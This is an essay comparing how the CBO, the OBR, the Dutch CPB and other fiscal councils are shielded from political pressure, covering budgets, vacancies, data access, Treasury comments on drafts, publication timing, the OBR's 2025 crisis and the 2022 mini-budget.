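None of these rules deals with what a director hopes to do next. *OECD criticizes Ottawa over ‘persistent delays’ in appointing new budget officer* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that the OECD's review of Canada's budget office recommends abolishing second terms, because a budget officer who wants one may soften the analysis. The CBO allows any number of terms, so for much of 2022 Swagel was estimating the cost of bills for a Congress whose leaders might soon decide whether to keep him. A job elsewhere can be just as tempting. Peter Orszag left the CBO in November 2008, about halfway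 through a term, and became President Obama's budget director. Nobody has shown that Orszag shaded any numbers to get the job, but protection from dismissal doesn't remove that temptation. A single long term would help, as would a ban on taking a political post for a year or two afterwards, though the ban would deter some good candidates.

### A forecaster inside a ministry

By these standards the CPB seems to have almost no protection. It belongs to the Ministry of Economic Affairs, and the minister decides its budget. Its staff are civil servants, and the cabinet appoints its director without anyone else's consent. Its main written protection is a set of instructions for the Dutch planning bureaus (*Aanwijzingen voor de Planbureaus*), which the prime minister issued in 2012. They forbid ministers to direct a bureau's research methods or the content of its reports, including the CPB's growth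 forecasts.

The instructions are only a government regulation, so a later prime minister could presumably change them without passing a law. Much of the CPB's remaining protection comes from custom. Interfering with its work would be risky for a minister, and the benefit wouldn't last long. The minister's coalition partners rely on the same figures, and the minister may be in opposition a few years later and want an honest costing of the party's manifesto. The EU's 2024 directive on budget frameworks adds some legal backing by requiring that national fiscal institutions have adequate and stable resources and take no instructions from the government.

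Another country could easily copy the text of the Dutch instructions, but not the eighty years of habit behind them or a party system in which parties rarely govern alone. Under a president who picks and dismisses ministers at will, the same text would leave the forecaster relying on a promise that its own boss could withdraw. A new AI forecasting unit in a prime minister's office would start in much the same position, so it would need protection in law from the beginning.

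### Who hires the staff and sets the budget

The CBO had 274 staff in March 2026 and a budget of $74.75 million for the year (Swagel 2026, *The Congressional Budget Office’s Request for Appropriations for Fiscal Year 2027*). Elmendorf told the Treasury Committee that the CBO is more than five times the size of the OBR, which implies that the OBR has roughly 50 staff. Its budget is a few million pounds. The CPB is between the two in size, with well over 100 staff.

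The difference in workload is smaller than the difference in headcount, because the Treasury and departmental analysts who help the OBR aren't on its payroll. A small staff is cheap, but it makes the OBR depend on people who answer to ministers.

All three bodies choose their own analysts. The CBO's director appoints the rest of its staff, and the Act requires that they, like the director, be chosen for their fitness without regard to party. The OBR's staff are civil servants, and some of them have worked at the Treasury or may want to later. Treasury experience probably helps them understand the tax system, but a critic could fairly ask whether the prospect of a job there makes them less independent.

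Politicians keep much more control over the money. Congress sets the CBO's budget every year, so the director has to ask for funds from the people whose bills the office costs. For 2026 the CBO requested $75.8 million, 8.2% more than the year before (Swagel, *Testimony on the Congressional Budget Office’s Request for Appropriations*). It received about $1 million less than it requested, which was still almost 7% more than the year before.

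Even so, the CBO is shrinking. In autumn 2025 it learned that intruders had gained access to some of its emails, and it expects to commit more than $7.1 million to cybersecurity in 2026. Congress provided $2.75 million above the CBO's original request for security, but this did not cover the extra cost. Because payroll costs were rising too, the CBO planned to cut its staff to about 268. For 2027 Swagel asked for $76.3 million, which would pay for a staff of 285. Costs like these can reduce the number of analysts even if nobody in Congress wants fewer of them. An office that gave forecasts to a head of government would be at least as attractive to hackers, so its budget should probably keep security money separate from money for analysis.

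The Treasury funds the OBR. Van Geest said her external review had found its resources broadly adequate. But the OBR knew its budget only one year ahead, a problem she believed the present Chancellor had fixed. She was more worried about the maintenance of its forecasting models, because "urgent things always take priority over important things". A forecaster short of staff will still publish on budget day but will put off repairing its models, and the errors may appear only years later, when few people will connect them with a cut in its funding.

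Communications staff are also easy to cut, since the forecasts will still appear without them. Scherie Nicol, who is responsible for fiscal institutions at the OECD, said in ECO News' *OECD recommends shielding appointments to the Public Finance Council from “political influence”* that most fiscal councils score very highly on independence but tend to fall short on communication. She thought the biggest risk was that nobody would read their work.

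### Sacking, starving and leaving the job empty

Van Geest told the Treasury Committee that underfunding a fiscal council is a bigger risk than sacking its head, because a sacking is "very visible". Too little money, she said, is "the way to kill an organisation", since it can no longer do the work and then loses its reputation. If she is right, British law gives more protection against the smaller risk, because the Chancellor needs the Committee's consent to dismiss the chair but not to cut the budget. Her review recommended that the Chancellor at least inform the Committee before making a major cut, though MPs still couldn't stop it.

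Hungary is the clearest case of a government destroying a fiscal council by removing its staff and funding. The Hungarian parliament created a Fiscal Council in 2008, with its own economists and three members on nine-year terms. In 2010 the council criticised the budget plans of Viktor Orbán's new government, which held two-thirds of the seats in parliament. The government's majority cut off the council's money for 2011 and abolished its staff, without seeking grounds to dismiss its chair, George Kopits. It then replaced the members with the central bank governor, the head of the State Audit Office and a chair named by the country's president. Hungary's new constitution later gave the reformed council a veto over the annual budget, which made it far more powerful on paper, but it had hardly any economists to advise it on when to use the veto.

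The nine-year terms were useless once the staff had gone, which supports van Geest's claim. Her explanation fits less well, because the staff were not removed quietly. Economists abroad protested, but publicity protects a council only when politicians have something to lose from it, and a government with a two-thirds majority could put up with the embarrassment.

In Canada, publicity worked better. Kevin Page became the first Parliamentary Budget Officer in 2008. He was an official within the Library of Parliament, and the cabinet could dismiss him at will. That October, during an election campaign, he published an estimate of the cost of the war in Afghanistan. The Library then held his office's budget at about C$1.8 million instead of the planned C$2.8 million. Page objected in public, opposition parties took up the cause, and the office eventually got the money. The dispute does not seem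 to have made the office timid, since in 2011 it estimated that new F-35 fighter jets would cost far more than the government had said.

A 2017 law removed several of these weaknesses. It separated the office from the Library, gave its head a seven-year term, allowed dismissal only for cause and required Parliament to approve the appointment. But when there is no permanent budget officer, the law lets the cabinet appoint an interim one for up to six months without Parliament's approval, and do so repeatedly.

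The term of Canada's budget officer ran out in September 2025, and the government had no successor ready. Over a holiday weekend it gave the job temporarily to Jason Jacques, a long-serving member of the office, who soon called the federal government's fiscal path "unsustainable". The opposition Conservatives claimed the government was using the interim title to keep Jacques on a "short leash". On 26 February 2026 The Canadian Press reported that Jacques's six-month term would end the following Monday and that the government had still named nobody. Without a budget officer, interim or permanent, the office could not publish fiscal analysis. The Privy Council Office, the prime minister's own department, said only that a selection process was under way.

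The OECD published its review in the same week, praising the Canadian office and criticising the "persistent delays" in appointing its head. Canada ranked first in the OECD's index of how effectively fiscal institutions make an impact. Even this top-ranked office might have had to stop publishing within days, although nobody had sacked its head or cut its budget.

Jacques was blunt even while planning to apply for the permanent job, which is some evidence against the worry that an interim head will go easy on the government to win the post. The evidence isn't strong, because a more cautious interim officer would have made no headlines, and nobody would know what that officer had decided not to publish.

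An empty post is a third danger, which van Geest's comparison leaves out. It may be the easiest for a government to get away with, because a late appointment nearly always has an innocent explanation, which is often true. The OBR spent more than half of 2026 without a permanent chair, and there is no sign that Reeves intended to weaken it. The best defence is a rule that takes effect without anyone's cooperation. The OECD wants Canada to require cross-party backing for interim arrangements, but parties that can't agree on a permanent head may not agree on a temporary one. The CBO's rule avoids this problem by letting the old director stay and putting the deputy in charge if the director leaves.

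## Getting the data while keeping ministers out of the forecast

A budget forecaster needs information from across government. The tax authority holds the tax returns, the welfare department knows how many people are claiming each benefit, and only the Treasury knows what the Chancellor is planning to announce. The forecaster has to get all of this without letting the people who supply it decide the forecast.

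### The right to information and explanations

The 2011 Act gives the OBR a right of access to all the government information it reasonably needs, and lets it demand explanations from whoever holds that information. The explanations matter as much as the data because a tax forecast rests on many assumptions, and it is hard to challenge an assumption without talking to the person who made it. The OBR's *Memorandum of understanding* with the Treasury and the departments that run taxes and benefits requires officials to be open even when the figures show that a minister will miss a target. The OBR keeps unannounced policies secret.

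The main exception is confidential information about individual taxpayers and benefit claimants. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, therefore forecasts tax revenue from records that the OBR can't see, and the Department for Work and Pensions does the same for benefits. The OBR supplies the assumptions about wages, prices and unemployment, questions the officials at "challenge meetings", and makes the final judgments.

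The government can also fail to answer. In 2016 ministers gave the carmaker Nissan assurances whose details they did not publish. The OBR asked the Treasury whether these might create a contingent liability, a cost the government would have to pay only if some event occurred. According to Chote's evidence in the Treasury Committee's *Autumn Statement 2016* (2016), the Treasury explained how it notifies Parliament of such liabilities but didn't say whether this was one, even after seeing the OBR's draft report. A junior minister later claimed there had not been time, though Chote could see nothing that would have prevented a reply. The Chancellor gave a fuller answer in a letter to the committee's chair, saying the business department had confirmed there was no new liability.

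The OBR has few ways to punish this sort of thing. The memorandum isn't legally binding, and disputes that officials can't settle go no higher than the OBR's chair and the civil servants who head the departments. But the OBR can embarrass a department by stating publicly when it lacks the time or information to judge a costing. The Treasury Committee also usually begins its hearing on each forecast by asking whether anyone withheld information or applied pressure.

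In the Lords Economic Affairs Committee's *The UK's fiscal framework* (2025), Chote agreed with Josephs that the real reason the OBR gets its data is that it is responsible for the official forecast. Before joining the OBR, he ran the Institute for Fiscal Studies and spent years second-guessing Treasury forecasts from outside. Outsiders could estimate income tax or sales tax decently if they had a good forecast of wages and consumer spending. But the worry in Gordon Brown's time was about how much tax financial companies would pay on their profits, and hardly anyone outside the Treasury had an estimate to compare with the official one.

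### One British forecast from start to finish

The forecast for the October 2026 Budget began on 20 July, when the OBR gave a new chancellor an assessment of the economy and the public finances. (A new chancellor in September 2022 also had a draft forecast, but announced large tax cuts without publishing a forecast.) According to the OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026), the Treasury announced the Budget date on 31 July, which met the normal requirement of ten weeks' notice. The table shows the usual timetable, based on the memorandum and the OBR's account of its methods.

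| Time before the Budget | What happens |
|---|---|
| At least 10 weeks | The Chancellor sets the date and commissions a forecast |
| About 6 weeks | The Chancellor receives the first pre-measures forecast |
| 2 to 3 weeks | The Chancellor receives the final pre-measures forecast |
| Just over a week | Deadline for telling the OBR about measures big enough to affect the economy |
| About 5 days | The OBR closes its forecast and usually sends the Treasury a draft report |
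| 24 hours | The Treasury receives the final text, which the OBR will not change again |
| Budget day | The OBR publishes the forecast once the Chancellor has finished speaking |

A pre-measures forecast shows where the public finances are heading before the Chancellor's new decisions are added. The OBR first forecasts the economy. Departments use that forecast to estimate each tax and each type of spending, and the OBR adds up the results to work out the headroom. It repeats this up to twice as new data arrive, and sends the results of each round to the Chancellor in confidence.

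At some point the OBR has to stop taking in new data so that the Chancellor can make decisions against a fixed forecast. The Treasury has wanted more time between the final pre-measures forecast and the Budget. That gap was normally 14 working days until autumn 2021, when the OBR extended it to 24 after discussions with the Treasury. The limit is now 21, except in exceptional circumstances. A longer gap makes decisions less rushed, but it also means the forecast uses older data. The pre-measures economic forecast for October 2026 used market prices from August, at least seven weeks before Budget day.

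Meanwhile, the Treasury shows the OBR a draft "scorecard", which lists the measures the Chancellor is considering. The department responsible for each measure writes a note estimating how much it would raise or cost each year. Discussion of a tax rise is mostly about how much income or spending the tax would apply to and how people would change their behaviour to avoid paying. The OBR asks for changes until it can certify the estimate as "reasonable and central". Very occasionally the two sides fail to agree, and the OBR uses its own figure in the forecast and explains why.

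The Treasury can keep adjusting the measures until a few days before the Budget to get the total it wants. This is a legitimate use of a forecast, because the Chancellor is changing the policy and not the estimate. But it can bias the budget even if every costing is honest. Suppose the Chancellor is considering 20 tax rises that would each raise 1 billion, and each costing is too high or too low by anything up to 200 million. If the Chancellor picks the five with the highest estimates, they will appear to raise about 5.7 billion, on average, but will actually raise 5 billion.

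Chancellors choose taxes for other reasons too, so the real effect is probably smaller. But the Treasury does look for favourable estimates. Andy King, a former member of the committee that runs the OBR, told the Lords committee that when the OBR became more willing to count the effects of policies on growth, the Treasury quickly worked out which evidence the OBR had accepted. He said there was soon a long list of measures that all relied on the same academic paper.

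### The American and Dutch arrangements

The CBO can keep a greater distance from the executive. It works from current law and the text of bills, so it does not need the president's unpublished plans. It also runs its own models of federal revenue. The Budget Act lets its director get data directly from executive agencies, and according to Elmendorf, the office kept its contact with the executive at staff level. The CBO's dealings with the White House include no real equivalent of the British practice of showing the finance minister several rounds of the forecast.

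This independence is expensive and is one reason the CBO needs so many more staff than the OBR. The CBO also has early contact with politicians, since members of Congress can ask for preliminary estimates while drafting a bill.

The CPB works more like the OBR on taxes. Ministries estimate the cost of tax measures, and the CPB checks whether the estimates are reasonable. This requires people who know the tax system well enough to recognise a bad estimate, but not a complete set of tax models.

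### The Chief Secretary and the OBR's draft

The OBR normally sends its draft report to the Treasury on the Friday before a Wednesday budget, so that the Chancellor's speech and documents will describe the forecast accurately. Before the Autumn Statement of December 2014, Treasury officials used this early access to suggest changes. In an email quoted in City AM's *Treasury Select Committee raises red flags after emails reveal Treasury meddling*, one official admitted that "we haven’t strictly stuck to the ‘factual changes only’ requests" and asked the OBR, "as usual", to consider the Treasury's suggestions and phrasing.

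The OBR removed the phrases "rather convoluted" and "top-sliced" from the draft. In *The 'independent' OBR changed its Economic Outlook after Treasury pressure, inquiry finds*, Stone (2016) counted seven exchanges in which the Treasury asked for changes to language or presentation. Other suggestions came from the office of Danny Alexander, then Chief Secretary to the Treasury, the minister in charge of public spending.

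The public found out only because *The Times* obtained emails under freedom-of-information law and reported on them in September 2015. The OBR logged its contacts with ministers, their private offices and their political advisers, but not messages between ordinary officials. A minister's request could therefore stay off the log if an official passed it on.

In the Treasury Committee's *Reappointment hearing for Chair of the Office for Budget Responsibility* (2015), Chote said the OBR would be in a pretty weak state if it couldn't cope with unsolicited drafting advice from a fairly junior official. He would consider interference serious if suggestions came repeatedly or with threats, and he promised to tell MPs if that happened. He also pointed out that the OBR had replaced the words "rather convoluted" with a separate paper showing how the "ridiculous formulation" had developed, which was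 more awkward for the government. The report's summary had also prominently stated that public spending was heading for its lowest share of GDP since the 1930s, which the Chancellor would hardly have chosen to emphasise.

The committee asked for all the correspondence about the draft. The OBR was reluctant at first, but the committee's staff did read it. The Treasury Committee's *Reviewing the Office for Budget Responsibility report* (2016) concluded that the Treasury's requests "clearly stray beyond the factual" and that the OBR had accepted some of them. The changes made no material difference to the analysis. But the committee found that such suggestions appeared routine, and it was particularly concerned about Alexander's. It thought a minister was highly unlikely to add anything useful to a technical fact-check. Andrew Tyrie, its Conservative chair, said the episode gave "the appearance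 of a Minister trying to lean on the OBR".

Accounts differ on whether Alexander got anything changed. The Independent's *Hands off the OBR, ministers and Treasury officials told* reported that both a minister and officials had succeeded, while the committee's summary mentions only officials' requests as accepted. The Treasury said everyone had "acted entirely properly", according to Public Finance's *Treasury broke rules of engagement with OBR, say MPs* (2016).

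Chote was right that the changes were trivial, but his definition of interference is too narrow. An official who asks politely before every budget can get some changes made without threatening anyone. Chote's approach also depends on a chair who resists pressure, and the committee noted that the OBR had not yet built a reputation separate from its leaders. A rule about the content of comments is easier to enforce, because anyone who reads the emails can see whether a suggestion corrected a fact.

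### Rules for commenting on a draft

The current memorandum has such a rule. Officials may correct facts, for instance if the OBR has misdescribed a policy that the government hasn't announced yet, but the OBR doesn't want their views on its wording or how it presents its conclusions. Early drafts go only to named people, who can still include ministers. The OBR publishes their names, except those of junior officials.

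If OBR staff receive a message that breaks or might break these rules, they pass it to the OBR's non-executive members, who oversee the organisation but don't write the forecast. The non-executives review these messages in the two weeks after publication and can raise concerns with the Treasury's top official or the Treasury Committee.

This is weaker than Tyrie's request that someone tell the committee's chair immediately. A review after publication can't stop a change, and the non-executives only see what OBR staff choose to report. An analyst who accepted a suggestion as an improvement would have no reason to mention it.

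It would be safer to record every comment on a draft automatically and let the non-executives read them all. The usual objection, that officials speak less freely on the record, applies mainly to the weeks when the OBR is still gathering information. Chote said he got useful intelligence from informal contact, sometimes because officials let things slip, and the committee agreed that routine publication of all exchanges could have "a chilling effect". Once the draft is with the Treasury, the OBR needs little from officials except corrections, so it would lose very little by keeping a complete record from then on. An office producing AI forecasts could keep such a record even more easily if officials had to submit their comments through the same system.

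### Are the OBR and the Treasury too close?

In evidence to the Treasury Committee in February 2026, the Resolution Foundation warned of "what may be an unsustainable level of entanglement" between the OBR and the Treasury. Their staff must communicate constantly, to tight deadlines, to prepare a budget. Sir David Ramsden, then the Treasury's chief economic adviser, said in the Treasury Committee's *Review of the scope and performance of the Office for Budget Responsibility* (2015) that "tens if not hundreds" of civil servants produce the costings that the OBR certifies. The OBR and the Treasury also jointly maintain their main economic model, and the OBR buys its human resources and finance services from the Treasury.

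The Foundation wants the OBR to have a larger budget, set separately from the Treasury's, so that it can do more of the analysis itself. If there is no extra money, the Foundation suggests the OBR could share the Bank of England's forecasting and computer systems. Those systems might need a lot of adapting. Chote told the Lords committee that the Bank's forecasts are unsuitable for forecasting the public finances, because the Bank doesn't need a detailed five-year view of the incomes and spending that produce tax revenue.

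There is little evidence that this closeness has biased the numbers. The committee's staff read the emails about the 2014 draft and found changes to the wording, but none that altered the analysis. However, they read the correspondence about only that one report, and only from its last few days, when the forecast was practically finished. They would not have seen pressure during the earlier rounds, or noticed if a department was always slightly optimistic about its own policies.

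Honest mistakes are probably the bigger danger. If an HMRC analyst misjudges how people will respond to a tax, people outside HMRC may not have the data to notice. HM Treasury's *Budget Information Security Review* (2026) could make this slightly worse, because it will restrict sensitive budget information to fewer officials to prevent leaks.

Extra staff would solve only part of the problem, because they still couldn't see the taxpayer records. A country setting up a new forecaster should give it secure access to anonymised records from the start, and enough analysts to redo a few of the largest costings from scratch each year without seeing the department's answer first. If the department's figures regularly turned out more favourable than the forecaster's, that would be a reason to check its other costings.

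## Deciding who publishes the forecast and when

A leader can ignore a private forecast without consequence, because people who haven't seen it can't ask why the policy went ahead in spite of it. Once the forecast is public, the opposition can quote it and investors can charge the government more to borrow. The leader can still go ahead with the policy, but will have to explain why.

Secrecy also lets a government reveal only the parts of a forecast that suit it. This may do more harm than ignoring the forecast, because it misleads the public with a claim that seems to have the forecaster's backing. Something similar happened in Britain in autumn 2025.

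Publishing a forecast doesn't help much if the publisher has a stake in what it shows. Before the OBR existed, the Treasury published a thick forecast book with the Budget. Miles told the Treasury Committee that people had come to see the book, with some justification, as a PR exercise, and that a very harsh critic might have compared it to Soviet propaganda.

### Three calendars

| | What it publishes | Who sees it first |
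|---|---|---|
| CBO | A baseline every year, and costings as bills move through Congress | Congress and the public, at about the same time |
| OBR | One forecast with the Budget and one in spring | The Chancellor, who had the final pre-measures forecast 40 days before the October 2026 Budget |
| CPB | Forecasts in March, August and September | Ministers, but the public sees the August forecast about a month before budget day |

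The CBO gives politicians almost no early access to its finished work. According to CBO's *Transparency at CBO* (2026), it sends each cost estimate to the bill's sponsor, the senior members of both parties on the relevant committees, and the budget committees, and posts it online at about the same time. A committee chair who dislikes an estimate therefore cannot suppress it. Elmendorf said that Congress sometimes moves too fast for the estimate to come out in time, though this is unusual.

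The one large exception is that the CBO keeps its work on a proposal confidential if the proposal isn't public. Without that promise, few members would ask for an early estimate, because opponents could use a bad one to attack them for an idea they might already have dropped. The drawback is that voters never learn which ideas members dropped after a bad estimate. But the CBO publishes its baseline, so everyone can see what Elmendorf called "what happens if policymakers go home".

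British law requires two OBR forecasts in each financial year, which runs from April to March, and lets the Chancellor choose the dates. In January 2026, Reeves (2026) confirmed in a written statement that the second forecast for 2025–26 would be published on 3 March, four weeks before the deadline at the end of the month. It came out 14 weeks after the November Budget, and the next forecast followed 34 weeks later, on 28 October.

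The long gap mattered because the March forecast went out of date. Conflict broke out in the Middle East at about the time it was made, and energy prices and interest rates rose sharply. By October the OBR expected inflation of 3.5% in 2027 instead of 2%, and borrowing about £11 billion a year higher than it had forecast in March, even before any new policy. The new Chancellor had the OBR's July assessment, but the March forecast was the latest official one published until Budget day.

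The Dutch had a similar problem and solved it by publishing more often. Their budget talks start from a forecast that the CPB publishes in March. The next forecast used to stay secret until parliament opened in September, but van Geest said that it leaked every time. The leaks came from the government, and opposition parties complained that ministers had numbers nobody else could see. The CPB's rule was to publish figures immediately if they leaked after it had discussed them with ministers. Because the leaks continued, it decided during her time as director to publish a forecast every August, before new budget measures are included. Dutch voters can now see where the public finances are heading while ministers still have time to change the budget.

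The OBR publishes later than the CPB but publishes more. Van Geest called it "far more transparent than the CPB ever was". Hughes, the OBR's former chair, told the Lords Economic Affairs Committee that the OBR would disclose any information it had that people wanted, unless there was a legal reason not to.

A forecaster can also publish everything and still go unread. Van Geest pointed out that the OBR's report on the long-run public finances comes out in July, when everyone goes on holiday. In September 2026 the Treasury Committee asked the government to make time for Parliament to debate the report.

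### Code, data and past mistakes

A published number is hard to challenge if nobody can see how the forecaster arrived at it. Almost all of the CBO's staff spend some time on a programme to deal with this. The office publishes computer code from its models, along with simpler tools that let users change an assumption and see the effect on the budget. In 2025 it released 51 data files. It also testified at five congressional hearings and then published answers to 37 further questions from members.

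The CBO also reviews its own errors. In 2025 it published reports on the accuracy of its debt and deficit projections, and another comparing its past economic forecasts with those of other organisations. When it updates a projection, it explains what has changed since the last one. This openness makes it hard for critics to claim that the office hid a bad forecast.

The programme's main weakness is timing. The CBO used new methods to estimate the economic effects of the 2025 tax and spending package, but published a working paper on them on 20 February 2026, more than seven months after Congress passed the package. The paper will help with the next big bill, but it came too late for anyone who wanted to dispute the estimate before the vote. The CBO admits that it has to balance transparency against answering Congress promptly.

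An AI forecaster's record of past errors would probably be more useful than its code. An outsider can learn very little from a large model's code about why it gave a particular probability, but anyone can check its old forecasts against what happened.

### The OBR's crisis of 2025

The OBR closed its confidential pre-measures forecast on 31 October 2025, almost four weeks before the Budget. Hughes told the Lords committee that in 25 years of working on fiscal policy he had never known so much speculation about a forecast.

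The OBR's own openness may have been part of the cause. It had begun publishing its forecast timetable in advance after being accused of moving dates to suit the Chancellor. Hughes thought the timetable gave journalists "a set of hooks" for their questions, but he didn't know why people had started answering them.

Norman Lamont, a former Conservative chancellor who sits on the Lords committee, went through the main episodes with him. Before the Budget, Reeves had repeatedly said that the OBR had lowered its productivity forecast, which would hurt tax revenue. On 4 November the Treasury briefed that income tax might rise. On 14 November it backed away from the idea, and briefings that the media attributed to Treasury sources suggested the forecast had improved.

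The OBR did not change its pre-measures forecast after 31 October, so a forecast revision can't be the reason the Treasury's plans changed between 4 and 14 November.

The productivity story was true but left out the good news. In Hansard's *OBR: Resignation of Chair* (2025), the Conservative MP John Glen said the OBR had told the Treasury Committee that, despite a £16 billion downgrade, there was still £4.2 billion of headroom on 31 October. The OBR had also raised its forecasts for inflation and wages, which increase tax revenue, and Hughes said this more than offset the lower productivity. Higher spending, including on welfare and debt interest, then made the overall position slightly worse than before.

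Reeves was on course to meet her target with £4.2 billion to spare. But someone who knew only that headroom had been £9.9 billion at the government's first Budget, and that the forecast had since been downgraded by £16 billion, would have concluded that she was going to miss the target by about £6 billion and had to raise taxes. She still had good reasons to raise them, since £4.2 billion is tiny beside the OBR's average forecast error of around £54 billion, and her Budget increased the headroom to just over £20 billion. But she was choosing to build a safety margin, and voters who heard only about the downgrade could easily have thought she had to raise taxes. Wera Hobhouse, a Liberal Democrat MP, said in Hansard's *Office for Budget Responsibility Forecasts Debate* (2025) that the difference between a "black hole" and a lack of headroom would be lost on most of her constituents. She may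 be right, but that makes it easier for a government to blur the two.

On the morning of the Budget, 26 November, people outside government opened the OBR's full report on its website before the Chancellor gave her speech. The OBR had set up the site wrongly, so its protections against early access didn't work. Hughes said the release disrupted Prime Minister's Questions and the Budget statement, and affected financial markets. The OBR's non-executive members investigated within days, with help from the cyber security expert Ciaran Martin. The government told MPs there was no evidence of hostile cyber activity, but the investigators had found that somebody also got early access to the March 2025 forecast. The Treasury promised to contact previous chancellors in case forecasts had been accessed early during their time in office, as Hansard records.

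Hughes had meanwhile prepared a letter to the chair of the Treasury Committee setting out how the pre-measures forecast had developed in the weeks before the Budget and when the OBR had closed it. He had meant to send it on Budget day, but the website failure took priority and the committee received it a few days later. He wanted to correct three rumours: that the OBR kept changing its mind, that it had improved the forecast at the last minute, and that it had picked a period of low interest rates to help the Treasury. He told the Lords committee that none was "remotely true". The OBR had made its main judgments at the start, and the bottom line had moved by only a few billion between the first and last rounds. Over the summer, it had chosen the dates for measuring interest rates, when nobody could have known whether they would help the Chancellor.

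The letter shows the value and the limits of an independent forecaster. An official inside the Treasury could hardly have contradicted the Treasury's sources in public. But even Hughes got the Treasury's agreement before publishing it, and the letter came out too late to affect the argument over what the Budget should contain.

The investigators reported on 1 December, and Hughes resigned the same day, taking full responsibility for the failings they found. His own account doesn't suggest that he lost his job because of his recent letter correcting the Treasury's sources. The website was the OBR's responsibility, and the failure was serious. Glen, who called him "a first-rate public servant", also thought he had been right to resign over the early release.

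His successors are less keen on such letters. OBR's *Annual report and accounts 2025-26* (2026) calls the letter an unusual step that the OBR doesn't intend to make standard practice, because it wants to protect the "private space" in which it develops a forecast. That is a good reason to keep early drafts secret, but a weaker one for staying silent once someone has misdescribed a finished forecast. A government that expects silence has less to fear from giving a misleading briefing.

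### Publishing through the government's website

The National Cyber Security Centre, a government agency, reviewed the OBR's earlier publications and reported in February 2026. It recommended that the OBR move its forecasts to GOV.UK, the government's main website, which has stronger security and better controls over the order in which documents appear. The Treasury published the March 2026 forecast there on the OBR's behalf. According to the OBR's *What's new*, the OBR will use GOV.UK for all its legally required and market-sensitive reports but is keeping its own website for now.

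This fixed a weakness, but the OBR now relies on the government's website to publish reports that may embarrass the government. The risk that a report fails to appear is small on Budget day, when MPs, journalists and traders are waiting for it and would notice within minutes. The risk would be greater for a report that nobody was expecting. An office that produced AI forecasts for a prime minister might often publish such reports, so it would need the right to publish on a site that the prime minister's staff don't control.

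The OBR also stopped publishing its full timetable in advance. In *Office for Budget Responsibility*, the Treasury minister James Murray (2026) quoted the government's security review, which said the OBR would withhold the timetable before the March forecast and then reconsider. On 10 September the OBR (2026) announced that it had agreed the timetable for the October forecast but would give the details only on publication day, which it did in the report's foreword.

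Those dates can change the forecast by billions of pounds. For its October 2026 economic forecast, the OBR used interest rates from the ten working days to 19 August. For the public finances, it used the five working days to 15 September, when the expected path of the Bank of England's interest rate was about a quarter of a percentage point higher. The OBR estimates that a one-point change in interest rates would change the government's debt interest costs by £16 billion. A quarter of a point would therefore change them by very roughly £4 billion, about as much as the headroom in October 2025.

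If the OBR reveals the dates only afterwards, outsiders can see which ones it used, but not whether it changed them partway through. To fix this, it could give the Treasury Committee a confidential copy of the timetable at the start. Journalists would have no advance dates to build stories around, and MPs could later compare the plan with what happened.

For October 2026, the Treasury also asked the OBR to share only the final round of the pre-measures forecast, which the Chancellor received on 18 September. Sharing fewer versions reduces the risk of leaks and of stories claiming that the forecast keeps changing, but it also gives the Chancellor less warning if the outlook is deteriorating.

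It is too early to say whether the new secrecy works. The OBR reports that speculation was "vastly reduced" before the March 2026 forecast, but that forecast came without major policy announcements or a formal assessment against the fiscal rules, so journalists had much less to speculate about.

### Should the pre-measures forecast come out before the Budget?

Britain could also make leaks pointless by publishing the pre-measures forecast once it is finished. The Resolution Foundation's *The OBR 15 years on* (2026) argues that this would give everyone fair access to the numbers, improve public debate and reduce speculation. Elmendorf and van Geest both supported the idea when the Treasury Committee asked them in May 2026. Elmendorf reasoned that people can't judge a policy's effect on the budget unless they know what would happen without it.

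Josephs was more cautious. He told the committee that transparency had to be weighed against the "unhelpful speculation" that early publication could cause. A published forecast might simply give everyone a firmer basis for guessing which taxes will rise. If it showed a shortfall, investors would have to wait weeks for the Chancellor's response. If it showed money to spare, ministers and lobbyists would start asking for it. Lord Razzall, another member of the Lords committee, suspected that Reeves had disguised her plan to increase the headroom in 2025 because the Conservatives would otherwise have demanded tax cuts and her own party more spending.

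The Treasury's pre-Budget report is also a discouraging precedent. The Treasury published it each autumn before 2010, and it was supposed to be an initial forecast that started the discussion of policy. Josephs recalled that over time it included more and more policy and in effect became a second Budget.

These drawbacks are real, but some of them also arise when a forecast leaks, as it did in 2025, and nobody can check a leak. If the OBR had published its forecast on 31 October, everyone would have known about the £4.2 billion of headroom, and unnamed sources couldn't have credited a change of plan to an improvement that never happened. The OBR could also publish early without exposing its unfinished work, by keeping the earlier rounds private and releasing only the final version. On balance, the case for publishing seems stronger, at least while the Treasury can't keep the forecast secret.

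Under Van Geest's older rule, the CPB published only if something leaked. This gives ministers a reason to keep quiet, but an official who wanted the forecast out could force publication by leaking it, and the forecaster would have to decide whether a vague newspaper story counted as a leak. Britain would also need to change its rules before adopting this approach, because the Chancellor sets the OBR's dates, whereas the CPB could decide for itself to publish.

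In April 2026 the House of Lords Economic Affairs Committee proposed a smaller change, which was to keep two forecasts a year but move the spring one so that the two are closer to six months apart. Its main aim was to reduce the pressure that chancellors face to announce new policy in spring when the next Budget is so far away. Hughes had told the committee that most other countries leave a gap of about six months and use the spring forecast as a health check and the start of budget discussions. Josephs described a slightly different pattern, in which many countries publish a preliminary forecast in summer, three or four months before the budget.

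With a Budget in late October, the Lords' timing would put the spring forecast in late April. Both forecasts would fall in the same financial year, so the legal duty to publish two could stay unchanged. In 2026, an April forecast could have included the rise in energy prices that the March one missed. But the April forecast would have been six months old by Budget day, and the Chancellor would still have had a newer forecast that nobody else could see.

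## The 2022 UK mini-budget and the law that followed

On 23 September 2022 Kwasi Kwarteng, who had been Chancellor for 17 days, announced about £45 billion a year of tax cuts without saying how he would pay for them. No OBR forecast accompanied the statement, although he had received a draft on his first day and turned down an offer to update it. Within a week the Bank of England was buying government bonds to protect pension funds, and within a month Kwarteng had lost his job and the prime minister, Liz Truss, had announced her resignation.

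This was a bypass, meaning that a government made a major decision without the independent analysis or based it on a substitute. This was legal. The Chancellor chooses when the OBR publishes, and Kwarteng didn't need a forecast because he called his statement a "Growth Plan" and not a Budget.

### From July to the statement

The OBR began work before it knew who the next chancellor would be. In July 2022 the Conservative Party was choosing a new leader, and both candidates, Truss and Rishi Sunak, had proposed an emergency budget for September. The Treasury agreed that preparations could start on 29 July, so that a forecast would be ready for a budget on 14 or 21 September (Dunton, 2022, *Treasury and OBR confirm emergency budget preparations began in July*).

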